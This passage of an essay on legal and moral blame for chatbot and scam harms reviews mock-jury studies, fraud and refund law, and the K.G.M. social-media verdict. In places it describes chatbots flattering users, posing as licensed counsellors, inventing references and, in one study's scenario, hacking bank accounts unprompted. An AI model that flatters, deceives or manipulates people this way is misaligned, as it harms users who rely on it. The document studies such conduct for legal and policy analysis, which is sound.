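By the first benchmark, the company should have ended up with 55%. A gave it only 47%, and the other 8 points went to the author (2) and the editor (6). The second benchmark divides each of the three original shares by 0.85 so that they add up to 100% again. A's answer matches it after rounding, so by this stricter measure A gave the company its full share. B gave the company too little by either measure, and even lowered its share although there was more fault to hand out than before. If a court reduces the victim's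 compensation by his share of the fault, A's change costs the author $2,000 and B's costs him $15,000.

Among the verdicts that had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 73% by the first benchmark and in 27% by the second. By the first benchmark, blame leaked only to the victim in 23 verdicts, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17.

Which figure is more informative depends on whether the company should answer for everything its system does. An employer generally has to answer for an employee's share of the fault, and Nguyen and colleagues give this as one reason to treat a company and its AI in the same way. A juror who faults a chatbot for reciting somebody's novel is objecting to how the company trained it, so the first benchmark seems right in that case. It's less obviously right for the data loss, where the restaurant owner had handed over a password and never mentioned that the server held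 his neighbour's files. Some of the fault that people first put on the AI may have been his. A's reason was that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", which is at least a considered view.

Ben is both the victim and the user, so any blame shifted to either would fall on him. The shift would go unnoticed because real juries can't assign the chatbot a percentage of the blame. This is a version of the moral crumple zone that researchers can measure. The participants were paid volunteers with university degrees who judged alone after reading one paragraph. Real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate together, and either could make the shift larger or smaller.

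### Whether people keep blame and money apart

The last phase tested whether people adjust the blame to get the payment they want. Some American rules give them a strong reason to. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. Under a milder rule, only victims with at least half of the fault get nothing. Two other rules can make a company pay the other defendant's share as well as its own. One applies if the company has any fault, and the other only if it has at least 51%.

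Nguyen and colleagues taught two-thirds of the participants one of these rules and the rest only rules without such thresholds. If jurors shape their verdicts to help victims, verdicts in the first group should have crossed the thresholds far more often. Only 10 of 258 did (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 in the other group (2.3%). After adjustment for participants' starting positions, learning a threshold rule made a result on the victim's side of the threshold about 4 percentage points more likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

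A few of the threshold crossings look deliberate. One participant first put 50% of the fault for the data loss on the victim, under the rule that bars recovery by anyone with half or more of the fault. The participant then lowered this to 49% and gave the same explanation. The change raised the victim's maximum recovery from $0 to $51,000. Nobody who crossed a threshold mentioned the money as a reason.

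Most people seem to treat blame and payment as separate questions, as critics of the "pie fallacy" argue they should. The evidence is weaker for some rules than for others. In the test of contributory negligence, fewer than a quarter of verdicts started with the victim's share of the blame in the range where a small change would have let the claim succeed.

### How a developer changes the blame of the user

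In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could give one party more blame without taking it from another, as percentages would require. In the study's story, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In one version Henry tells it to break into the accounts, while in another he only asks it to "generate money quickly" and it hacks the accounts without being told to.

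| Version of the story | Blame of user | Blame of AI | Blame of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| The same, and the developer released the system despite worrying test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| The same, and the developer skipped adequate safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Adding a careless developer to the story did not reduce participants' blame of Henry when he ordered a crime. When his request was innocent, it lowered his blame from 50 to 36, even though the new version also made him look worse. It said that he had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised, and that the developer expected users to watch it continuously. Participants evidently gave the developer's instruction little weight, so a company that relies on a disclaimer under the chat window may get little protection from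 blame. However, the drop is only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing groups that Carro and Lagnado recruited separately.

One explanation is that the developer's failure gives Henry an excuse, since an ordinary user may assume that somebody has tested the product. But another of their experiments, which had no developer in the story, suggests a less reasonable explanation. The story described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, which together did only what the single system had done before. Nothing about Henry had changed, yet blame of the innocent Henry fell even further, to 28. People seem to spread blame over however many parties a story mentions, even when their ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total.

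Judgments of what Henry could have foreseen also fell, from 42 to 25 when the developer appeared and to 18 when the AI had two parts, even though neither change gave him less information.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI made the suggestion and Henry did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, participants gave him 87 and the AI 57. When the AI only told him to make money and hacking was his own idea, he got 94 and the AI 26. This resembles the case of Brian, who talks Fannie into murder, and participants largely agreed with Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander that the persuaded person remains responsible. But Henry, like Fannie, knew what he was doing, so we can infer little about Ben from this result.

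### Who comes first, the user or the company?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility in a series of short cases, with 1 as the most responsible. On average, they held users most responsible, at about 1.8, followed by developers and deployers at about 2.0 and the AI at about 2.2.

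The order partly reflects the choice of cases. In one, someone uses AI to run a deliberate misinformation campaign, and in several others a user passes on AI output without checking it and someone else suffers. In another, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and it isn't clear whether "the user" means the restaurant or the customer. The word "responsible" can also be read in several ways. A participant who ranks a student first for copying a wrong answer into his homework may mean only that the student caused his own bad mark.

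The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Participants read articles that described models as thinking and deciding, or the same articles with such language removed. The results for responsibility were six to seven times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one. In the mock-jury experiment, people who saw more of a mind in everyday AI systems were also at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI. So people probably don't blame chatbots mainly because they mistake them for persons, and a company that described its product more soberly probably wouldn't lead the public to redirect that blame.

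Even alarming articles about catastrophic risks barely changed the rankings of users and developers, although they made readers think worse of AI's effect on society. These were the effects of a single sitting, and years of such articles might do more.

### Influence that people do not notice

In all these cases the harm is obvious. Flattery is different because the people judging it may miss it too. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about eleven short exchanges. Each exchange had a neutral reply and a manipulative one, and the interviewers did not say which was which. If a participant found nothing manipulative, the interviewer explained the pattern before going on.

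Nearly all participants spotted a reply with product recommendations slipped in, but only half noticed anything wrong with one that heavily praised the user's intelligence. One participant who knew little about AI said she would have believed that she was in the top 1 or 2%.

People assigned blame differently depending on what the chatbot did. When it posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company, perhaps because a false licence looks more deliberate than a made-up reference, which looks like a malfunction. Six people held the user responsible for the effects of flattery, one of them because users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Another thought that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area".

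Shi and colleagues report that participants who noticed a pattern and thought it deceptive often blamed deliberate design. When participants didn't notice a pattern, or it seemed normal to them, they shifted responsibility towards the model or the user. The paper gives no counts for this shift, which would be hard to measure precisely with 34 young people. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for anyone in Ben's position. The scam analogy gives users a better excuse when an influence is harder to notice. But the people judging Ben may not notice it either, and then they see only a man who believed a compliment. A company may therefore escape more of the blame by hiding its influence well.

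### Blaming the victims of fraud

The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people blame victims who have done little or nothing wrong because they want to believe in a just world, where everybody gets what they deserve. If they can't put an injustice right, they can protect this belief by deciding that the victim was not so innocent. In *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (1966), Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks but was acting. Students who were able to end her suffering thought better of her than students who expected it to continue.

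The explanation fits fraud well. Neighbours who think Ana lost £10,000 because she was greedy or foolish can tell themselves that they are too sensible to be defrauded. Hindsight is another possible explanation, since a neighbour who knows how the story ended may sincerely think the signs were obvious. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart because in both cases people say that she should have known.

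Fraud victims often blame themselves, as their critics do. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, a charity set up by the body that oversees American stockbrokers, surveyed fraud victims for *Non-Traditional Costs of Financial Fraud* (2015) and found that nearly half did so. *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022), a later report from the foundation, argues that public blame makes victims ashamed and so discourages them from coming forward. According to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which covers unreported crimes as well as reported ones, fewer than one fraud in seven reaches the authorities. Shame is only part of the reason, since some victims have lost little and others expect the police to do nothing.

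In both fraud and chatbot cases, the main culprit is often out of reach. A fraudster may have vanished abroad, and an AI system can't stand trial, so people who want to blame somebody have to choose among those who remain. Nguyen and colleagues showed that some blame shifts to victims when participants can no longer blame the AI. They did not test whether the same happens with scammers, because participants never had the option of blaming the scammer. A version of the kidnapping case that first offered that option and then removed it would show whether blame also shifts to fraud victims.

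The differences are at least as large. Even someone who thinks Ana was a fool will normally agree that the fraudster is a criminal. The people Shi and colleagues interviewed were split over whether to blame the company, the model or the user, which suggests that there is no such agreement about Ben. Ana also knows what happened to her once the adviser disappears with her money, whereas Ben may never find out. Many businesses fail, so when his does, he concludes that he was a poor businessman. Fraud victims who keep quiet often do so out of shame, but many people in Ben's position would keep quiet because they don't know there is anything to report.

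If users blame themselves or their luck, few will complain, and the company can later cite the small number of complaints as evidence that it had no reason to foresee the harm. That defense is weak if the company could have measured how much its chatbot flattered users.

### What popular blame can settle

These studies help predict what juries and the public will do, and they show which considerations people treat as relevant. Nguyen and colleagues tested a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others that blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone caused it, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. Philosophers ask about roughly the same things. When a participant thought that one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would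 have given 58%.

People agreed much less on how much blame each party deserved. When a participant attributed the same duty and ability to two parties, their shares of blame were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% under random shuffling. If a jury finds Ben 30% at fault, its judgment that he is less to blame than the company may be reliable, but there is little reason to trust the 30% figure itself.

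A survey can't show how much blame Ben deserves, because respondents may be prejudiced, as they would be about gamblers in a town that despises them. But we don't have to ignore popular judgments, and a sensible test is whether the blame changes with facts relevant to a person's knowledge or control. People were right to blame Henry more when he ordered the hack than when he asked for money, because in ordering the hack he knew what he was asking for. They also judged him differently when the story described the AI as two components, but that change deserves no weight because the description has nothing to do with him. Blame placed on a user because the observer overlooked the flattery deserves no weight either.

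By this test, the blame that shifts to victims is mostly suspect. Between the first phase and the second, participants learned about the legal status of AI systems but nothing about the victims. Neither the novelist whose book was stolen nor the family that paid the kidnapper had done anything further.

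## How fraud law and bank refund rules treat a careless victim

Judges and regulators have to decide who bears the loss from a scam, even though people disagree about how much to blame the victim. In England and most other common-law countries, a fraudster can't reduce what he owes by proving that his victim was careless. British payment firms must also refund most victims of one common type of fraud, even though the firms didn't deceive anyone. If a user harmed by a chatbot resembles a scam victim, there is a case for treating him similarly.

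### Deceit and the careless victim

A fraud victim who sues for damages brings a claim called deceit. The leading English case, *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), involved an unsympathetic victim. Standard Chartered had confirmed a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents by a certain date. The seller, Oakprime, presented a falsely dated shipping document after the deadline, and Standard Chartered paid anyway. To get its money back, it falsely told the bank that had issued the letter that the documents had arrived on time, but that bank refused to pay.

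Standard Chartered then sued the people behind the false document. The Court of Appeal held that the bank's own attempt to deceive did not defeat its claim, as O'Hanlon reported in *Thursday law report* (1999). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a victim's negligence is no defence to a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the Law Gazette's *Banking law*. So the bank's carelessness could not reduce its damages.

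The Lords also reaffirmed *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), which the summary *Fraudulent Misrepresentation by Company Director* describes. A company's directors had raised money by promising to spend it on buildings, horses and vans, when they meant to pay off debts. One lender also wrongly believed that the company's property secured his loan. He won because the lie was one of his reasons for lending, and his own mistake did not defeat his claim. Similarly, Ana could recover all £10,000 even if she also believed, for no good reason, that nobody with an office in the City of London would cheat her.

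One argument for this rule is that fraudsters choose their victims. If carelessness reduced the damages, fraudsters would owe less for cheating the people who are easiest to cheat. Because this argument is about the fraudster's conduct, a judge can think Ana was foolish and still order the fraudster to repay everything.

### How foolish a victim may be

American law has a similar rule with an explicit limit. Under section 545A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless victim can recover if he was justified in relying on the lie. The Restatement's examples show how little care this requires. A buyer who accepts a seller's word that land has no mortgage can recover, even if he could have found the mortgage by crossing the street to a public register. But a buyer who is told that a horse is sound can't recover if he saw the horse before paying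 and it had only one eye.

Under this standard, Ana's failure to look up her adviser would not count against her, but paying after her bank had shown her proof of the fraud would. The Restatement compares someone who goes ahead knowing the truth to someone who accepts a risk. If Levy is right that some romance scam victims bet on a story they think is probably false, those victims might find it hard to show that they justifiably relied on it.

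Many American courts now expect more of victims. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), an article from Georgetown University's law school, argues that these courts began to require reasonable reliance in the mid-twentieth century. This standard compares the victim with a sensible member of the public, whereas justifiable reliance takes account of the victim's own abilities and experience. A fraudster can escape liability by persuading a court that a reasonable person would not have believed him. The article describes this as effectively a defence of contributory negligence, and notes that no other common-law country allows it. Trusting and lonely people lose most from the change because they are the most likely to believe something that others would doubt.

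### When the speaker was only careless

A victim's carelessness matters more in claims for negligent misstatement (also called negligent misrepresentation, as in the Air Canada case), where the speaker was careless rather than dishonest. A Californian court explained in a 1990 ruling, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, that judges in negligence claims consider how reasonably the plaintiff acted when they assess the plaintiff's own negligence. The court discussed a welder with 18 years' experience who was injured while working on a tank of flammable liquid, after a company president had assured him that it had been "cleaned out". It is fair to ask whether such an experienced welder should have checked. English courts can likewise reduce a careless claimant's damages under a 1945 Act, but not in a claim for deceit.

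If a court found Ben 30% at fault for his £10,000 loss, he would recover £7,000 from a company that was negligent but the full £10,000 from one that deceived him. The £3,000 difference depends entirely on the company's state of mind, because Ben knew and did the same things in both cases.

That is a problem for the scam analogy, whose second premise is that a lack of knowledge excuses the victim. People misled by an honest mistake lack knowledge too, yet courts may still reduce their damages if they were careless. Courts overlook a fraud victim's carelessness because the defendant was dishonest, so Ben can't claim the same treatment just by showing that the company knew more than he did. He would have to show that somebody there knew the praise was unreliable, or didn't care whether it was, and meant users to rely on it. The car dealer who didn't check the brakes could count as dishonest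 under the same test.

### Britain's refund rule

A right to sue is of little use to Ana if her adviser has vanished. In Britain she can ask her bank for a refund, because she is a victim of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund these victims under rules set out in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025).

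- **Coverage.** The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay another British account through Faster Payments, which carries most British bank transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large and urgent ones.
- **Cap and excess.** A firm need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- **Split.** The victim's own firm pays the refund, normally within five business days, and recovers half of it from the firm that received the money.
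- **Exceptions.** The firm can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. It can also refuse claims made more than 13 months after the last payment.
- **Vulnerable customers.** The firm may not apply the excess or the gross-negligence exception to them.

Under the Payment Systems Regulator's guidance, *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement* (2023), gross negligence requires a "significant degree of carelessness", which is more than ordinary negligence, and the firm has to prove it. Customers have only four duties: to take account of specific warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer reasonable questions about their claim, and let the firm inform the police. Only the first concerns what they do before paying. Ana therefore has no duty to check a register of advisers, and her bank can't impose one through its terms and conditions.

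A warning counts against a customer only if the bank tailors it to her, the payment and the suspected scam, and makes clear how likely a scam is. A standard message that appears with every transfer doesn't qualify. Even a customer who pays after a proper warning is not automatically grossly negligent, because the bank must consider how certain the warning was and how much influence the fraudster had over her. The leaflet that Ana threw away would not count against her, though it could count heavily against her if the bank had called and named her adviser as a probable fraudster.

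Sorell and Whitty count an earlier bad experience against a repeat victim. The regulator also lets firms consider a customer's past claims, but warns them that repeated losses to similar scams may be a sign of vulnerability.

Suppose Ana sent her £10,000 through Faster Payments and reported the fraud in time.

| Ana's situation | Ana gets back | Her bank bears | The receiving firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
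| Careless, but not grossly negligent | £9,900 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
| Vulnerable to this scam | £10,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Grossly negligent and not vulnerable | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| She paid an account abroad | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The first row assumes that Ana's bank deducts the full excess. The refund rules have no sliding scale between the first row and the third. A court that found Ana 30% at fault might deduct £3,000, but her bank can deduct only £100 unless she was grossly careless, in which case it can refuse to pay anything.

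Some of the limits have nothing to do with the victim's conduct. Payments to accounts abroad are excluded, although paying one is no more careless than paying an account in Leeds. A romance scam victim who lost £240,000 would be entitled to only £85,000, however skilful the deception. The 13-month limit may also exclude many people in Ana's position. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, reports that investment scams can take up to 18 months on average to come to light. A victim can therefore lose her refund because the fraudster hid the crime well. The rule is a way of sharing out losses, so Ana's £9,900 refund should not be read as a finding that she was 99% innocent.

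Banks also interpret the rule differently. Frontier Economics found that one firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never refused a claim for that reason. The share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%, depending on the firm.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that many firms argued during consultation that the rule would create moral hazard, especially if only gross negligence could defeat a claim. The regulator included the excess and the cap, then £415,000, partly to limit this risk, according to its March 2024 briefing slides, *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 1* (2024).

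The official data give little support to the objection that refunds make people careless. In the first 18 months of the refund rules, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified, and refused 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, they refused 2% for that reason. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious.

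Refund refusals are a poor measure of how careful customers are. Firms told Frontier Economics that they found the gross negligence exception hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. And if a million people became slightly less careful, but none became grossly negligent, the refusal rate would not change.

In a January 2025 survey, three months after the refund rule began, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and only half of victims sought a refund. The rule can't have made people less careful if they had never heard of it, although some may assume that banks refund fraud anyway. Awareness may have grown since the survey. People also have reasons to be careful even if they expect a refund, because 85% of victims reported lasting effects and many feel shame and distress.

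Frontier Economics found that monthly fraud losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the first year of the refund rule than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. Losses should have risen if people had become much more careless and nothing else had changed. However, banks were improving their fraud controls at the same time, so a small decline in caution could have gone unnoticed.

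UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes that picture and reported that losses rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid, so many of the scams in the 2025 figure probably happened before the rule began. This difference in timing is a less convincing explanation for the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from this type of fraud were 22% higher than a year earlier and cases 25% higher. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, such as paying for a phone that never arrives, which people usually discover quickly.

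These figures still don't show that refunds made people careless, partly because they include payments that the rule doesn't cover. Fraud seems to have grown fastest among those payments, the opposite of what we would expect if refunds were the cause. Losses on international transfers, which the rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? also noted a sharp rise in transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either. Fraudsters moving to payments that banks watch less closely would explain this pattern better than careless customers would.

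The clearest change in behaviour was among the firms that received stolen money. Before the rule, they generally paid nothing towards the victim's refund. Once they had to pay half, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Making victims bear the loss had created its own moral hazard, because it gave these firms little financial reason to stop serving fraudsters.

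Frontier Economics put firms' extra prevention costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million saved. But if the rule caused the whole rise in international fraud, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as others, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. The financial case is therefore more finely balanced than the £73 million saving suggests, even though the fear about careless customers looks exaggerated.

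### Singapore and Australia

As of June 2026, the UK was still the only country that required refunds for this kind of fraud, according to the Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers. Singapore and Australia have chosen rules that depend more on whether a firm met its duties.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing in which a criminal imitates a real organisation online, obtains a customer's login details and takes her money without her permission. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending an immediate alert about an outgoing payment, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed to block fraudulent text messages as required, the telecoms company bears the loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears all of it. How careful she was makes no difference at any of these steps. Ana would get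 nothing under the framework because she authorised her payment.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework goes further by including digital platforms. The Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) proposed covering social media, search engines and instant messaging, alongside banks and telecoms companies. The government designated the first businesses in May 2026, but most of their duties begin only on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page of ASIC, the country's financial regulator. The framework has six principles, covering governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting, and three of them require firms to take "reasonable steps", according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

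Firms that break the Australian rules risk penalties of up to A$50 million, and victims will be able to sue them for damages. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the draft rules would provide automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. Ana lost more than that, so she would probably need to show that a firm had failed her. For example, she could show that a social network kept running her adviser's advertisement after other victims had reported it.

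British banks want platforms to take on more responsibility too. Business Quarter reports that 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms, yet only payment firms have to refund the victims. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a consultation for December 2026 that includes collecting data on the platforms fraudsters use, but not making those platforms pay.

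### What an equivalent rule would give Ben

Under the existing British rule, Ben gets no refund. His money went to real suppliers who delivered what he ordered, and the rule excludes disputes with legitimate suppliers. No fraudster deceived him about whom he was paying or what for.

An equivalent rule for chatbots would have to make the company pay, perhaps with the cost split equally between the developer and deployer, as it is between the two banks. The table shows what Ben would receive under different rules, assuming he would have kept his £10,000 without the praise and a court would find him 30% at fault.

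| Rule applied to the company | What would trigger payment | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The company knew the praise was unreliable, or didn't care, and meant him to rely on it | £10,000 |
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed him care and failed to take it | £7,000 |
| British-style refund | He relied on unwarranted praise and was not grossly negligent | £9,900 |
| Singapore-style duties | The company broke a listed duty | £10,000, or nothing if it broke none |

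Ben would do surprisingly well under the British-style rule. The notice that chatbots can make mistakes is the kind of standard warning that banks can't rely on. His failure to consult an accountant wouldn't count against him either, just as Ana's failure to check a register doesn't count against her. Anyone who uses the scam analogy to decide compensation has to accept that Ben should recover 99% of his loss, even though he had three weeks to ask somebody else.

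Such a rule would create a much greater moral hazard than the one for bank transfers. Ana's refund covers fraud, not genuine investments that fail, so it gives her no reason to gamble. But suppose Ben's venture has a 20% chance of making him £20,000 and an 80% chance of losing his £10,000. On average he would lose £4,000. If the company refunded £9,900 whenever the business failed, he would gain £3,920 on average, because he would keep any profit while the company bore nearly all of any loss. Even a user who knew that the praise was worthless would have a reason to invest. The reassuring British evidence therefore may not apply to chatbots.

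Claims like Ben's would also be harder to check. A bank can usually establish within days that an investment did not exist. For Ben, somebody would have to decide whether his plan was already bad when the chatbot praised it or was merely unlucky, and whether he would have gone ahead without the praise.

A rule based on duties, as in Singapore and Australia, would not make companies compensate users for every failed business. It could require companies to measure how often their chatbots praise bad plans, correct the fault if the rate is high, and advise users to get an outside opinion before spending large sums. A company that did all of this would owe nothing. If it did none of it, it would have to compensate users whose losses resulted from the failure, so Ben would still have to show that he would have listened to criticism of his plan or to advice to get an outside opinion.

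## Court cases over feeds and chatbots

By December 2026, a Californian jury had decided one user's claim over attention-holding feeds, but the suits over ChatGPT had not moved beyond allegations and defences. Unlike a philosopher, who can simply say that a company deserves most of the blame, a jury has to give the company's share as a percentage.

### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

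The plaintiff, K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She claimed that endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had made her use both compulsively, and that this had worsened her anxiety and depression. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, which left Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

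Section 230 of a 1996 federal law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers based their case on the products' design. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case go ahead. She reasoned that a company can be liable for harm from endless scrolling itself, even if the scrolling also led the user to harmful posts. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) that jurors had to disregard the content K.G.M. had watched.

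K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury internal documents, including YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s troubles on her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

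On 25 March 2026, the jury found against both companies. It answered yes to every question in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and to the same questions in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Its findings about each company were:

- **Negligence.** The company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
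- **Foreseeable danger.** It knew, or should reasonably have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way.
- **Hidden danger.** It knew, or should reasonably have known, that users would not realise the danger.
- **Failure to warn.** It did not warn adequately, a reasonable company would have, and this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

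K.G.M. needed nine of the 12 jurors' votes. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the jury voted 10 to 2 on negligence, but only 9 to 3 on the damages and how to divide them.

| | Meta (70%) | YouTube (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages, for her harm | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages, to punish and deter | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |

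The finding of hidden danger is close to the third and fourth premises of the scam analogy, that companies know more than users and that users can't reasonably close the gap. But "should have known" is weaker than "knew", because it can be true of a company that never looked for the danger. The finding is also easier to accept about a child of nine than about Ben, an adult who had heard that chatbots make mistakes.

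Punitive damages required something worse than carelessness, and the jurors found by clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". A single question covered all three, so the jurors did not specifically find that anyone lied to K.G.M. When Kuhl later upheld the award, she described Meta's conduct as "a willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. That makes Meta more like the dealer who vouches for brakes he has never checked than like Ana's adviser.

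### Whom the jurors could hold responsible

*Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required the jurors to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, with no line for K.G.M., her parents, TikTok or Snap. The 70/30 split is therefore not a finding that K.G.M. and her family bore none of the responsibility.

California's standard form for cases in which the plaintiff may have been careless includes a line for the plaintiff, as reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2003). The K.G.M. forms don't show why hers was missing. Meta and YouTube may have thought blaming a child would offend the jury. Blaming her might also have gained them little, because California compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age.

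The companies brought up K.G.M.'s family. Jurors could not assign the family a share of responsibility, so they could use the evidence about her home only to decide whether the platforms had contributed to her harm and how much money to award. Google's lawyer also told jurors that users ultimately control how they use their devices. K.G.M. testified that things like cyberbullying made her feel bad, but that staying away from social media made her feel worse.

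### Appeals and settlements

On 9 June 2026, Kuhl refused the companies a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 argument, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Her ruling left all $6 million in place, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

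K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties in thousands of similar suits estimate what their cases are worth. The later bellwethers ended without verdicts. In May 2026, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district before a federal trial (Atkins, 2026, *Meta, Others Settle Bellwether School Case Set For June Trial*).

In July, R.K.C., a minor from Florida, dropped his case against Meta days before jury selection. He had already settled with the other three companies. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) reports that Meta paid him nothing. Meta had argued that he opened his accounts about six months before suing and spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram.

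Another Los Angeles trial was due to start at the end of October. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). On 2 November, Snap settled with two plaintiffs, which ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

States have sued too. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of consumer-protection law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The New Mexico case fits the comparison with scams better than K.G.M.'s does, because the wrongdoing the jury found included misleading people.

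A larger trial of states' claims against Meta opened in August with a jury that could only advise the judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Meta social media trial*). Meta settled with state attorneys general the same month.

### Why a verdict is an imperfect measure of blame

Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies "to blame for" K.G.M.'s depression and anxiety. The jurors found only that the companies were a substantial factor in that harm, which means that they contributed more than trivially to it. Jurors could therefore believe that her home life did more damage than Instagram and still find against Meta.

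The jurors also couldn't count some things that matter morally in judging Meta's conduct, such as what Instagram showed a nine-year-old, because of Section 230. If an appeal court decides that Section 230 or the right to free speech also protects endless scrolling, K.G.M. could lose her award even though nobody's conduct had changed.

The amounts are even less reliable as a measure of blame. Two jurors said afterwards that the jury reached $6 million by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what K.G.M. had gone through and what work she could do. They added that Zuckerberg's testimony "didn't sit well with us". A witness who seems to change his story may be hiding something or may be badly prepared, and poor preparation has no bearing on how Instagram affected a child years earlier.

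Settlements make it harder to generalise from the cases that reach a jury. A company that did nothing wrong may pay to avoid a risky trial, and a plaintiff may drop a good case because it has become too hard to prove. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Daily Journal that both sides were trying to "curate" the trials to get favourable results. If so, the cases that go to trial are a poor sample of the harm that feeds cause.

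Still, these jurors knew far more than most people with an opinion about Instagram. They saw internal documents, heard lawyers cross-examine Zuckerberg and deliberated for nine days. Their finding that the companies should have foreseen the danger deserves more weight than the percentages. Mock jurors likewise agreed more on who was more at fault than on how much more.

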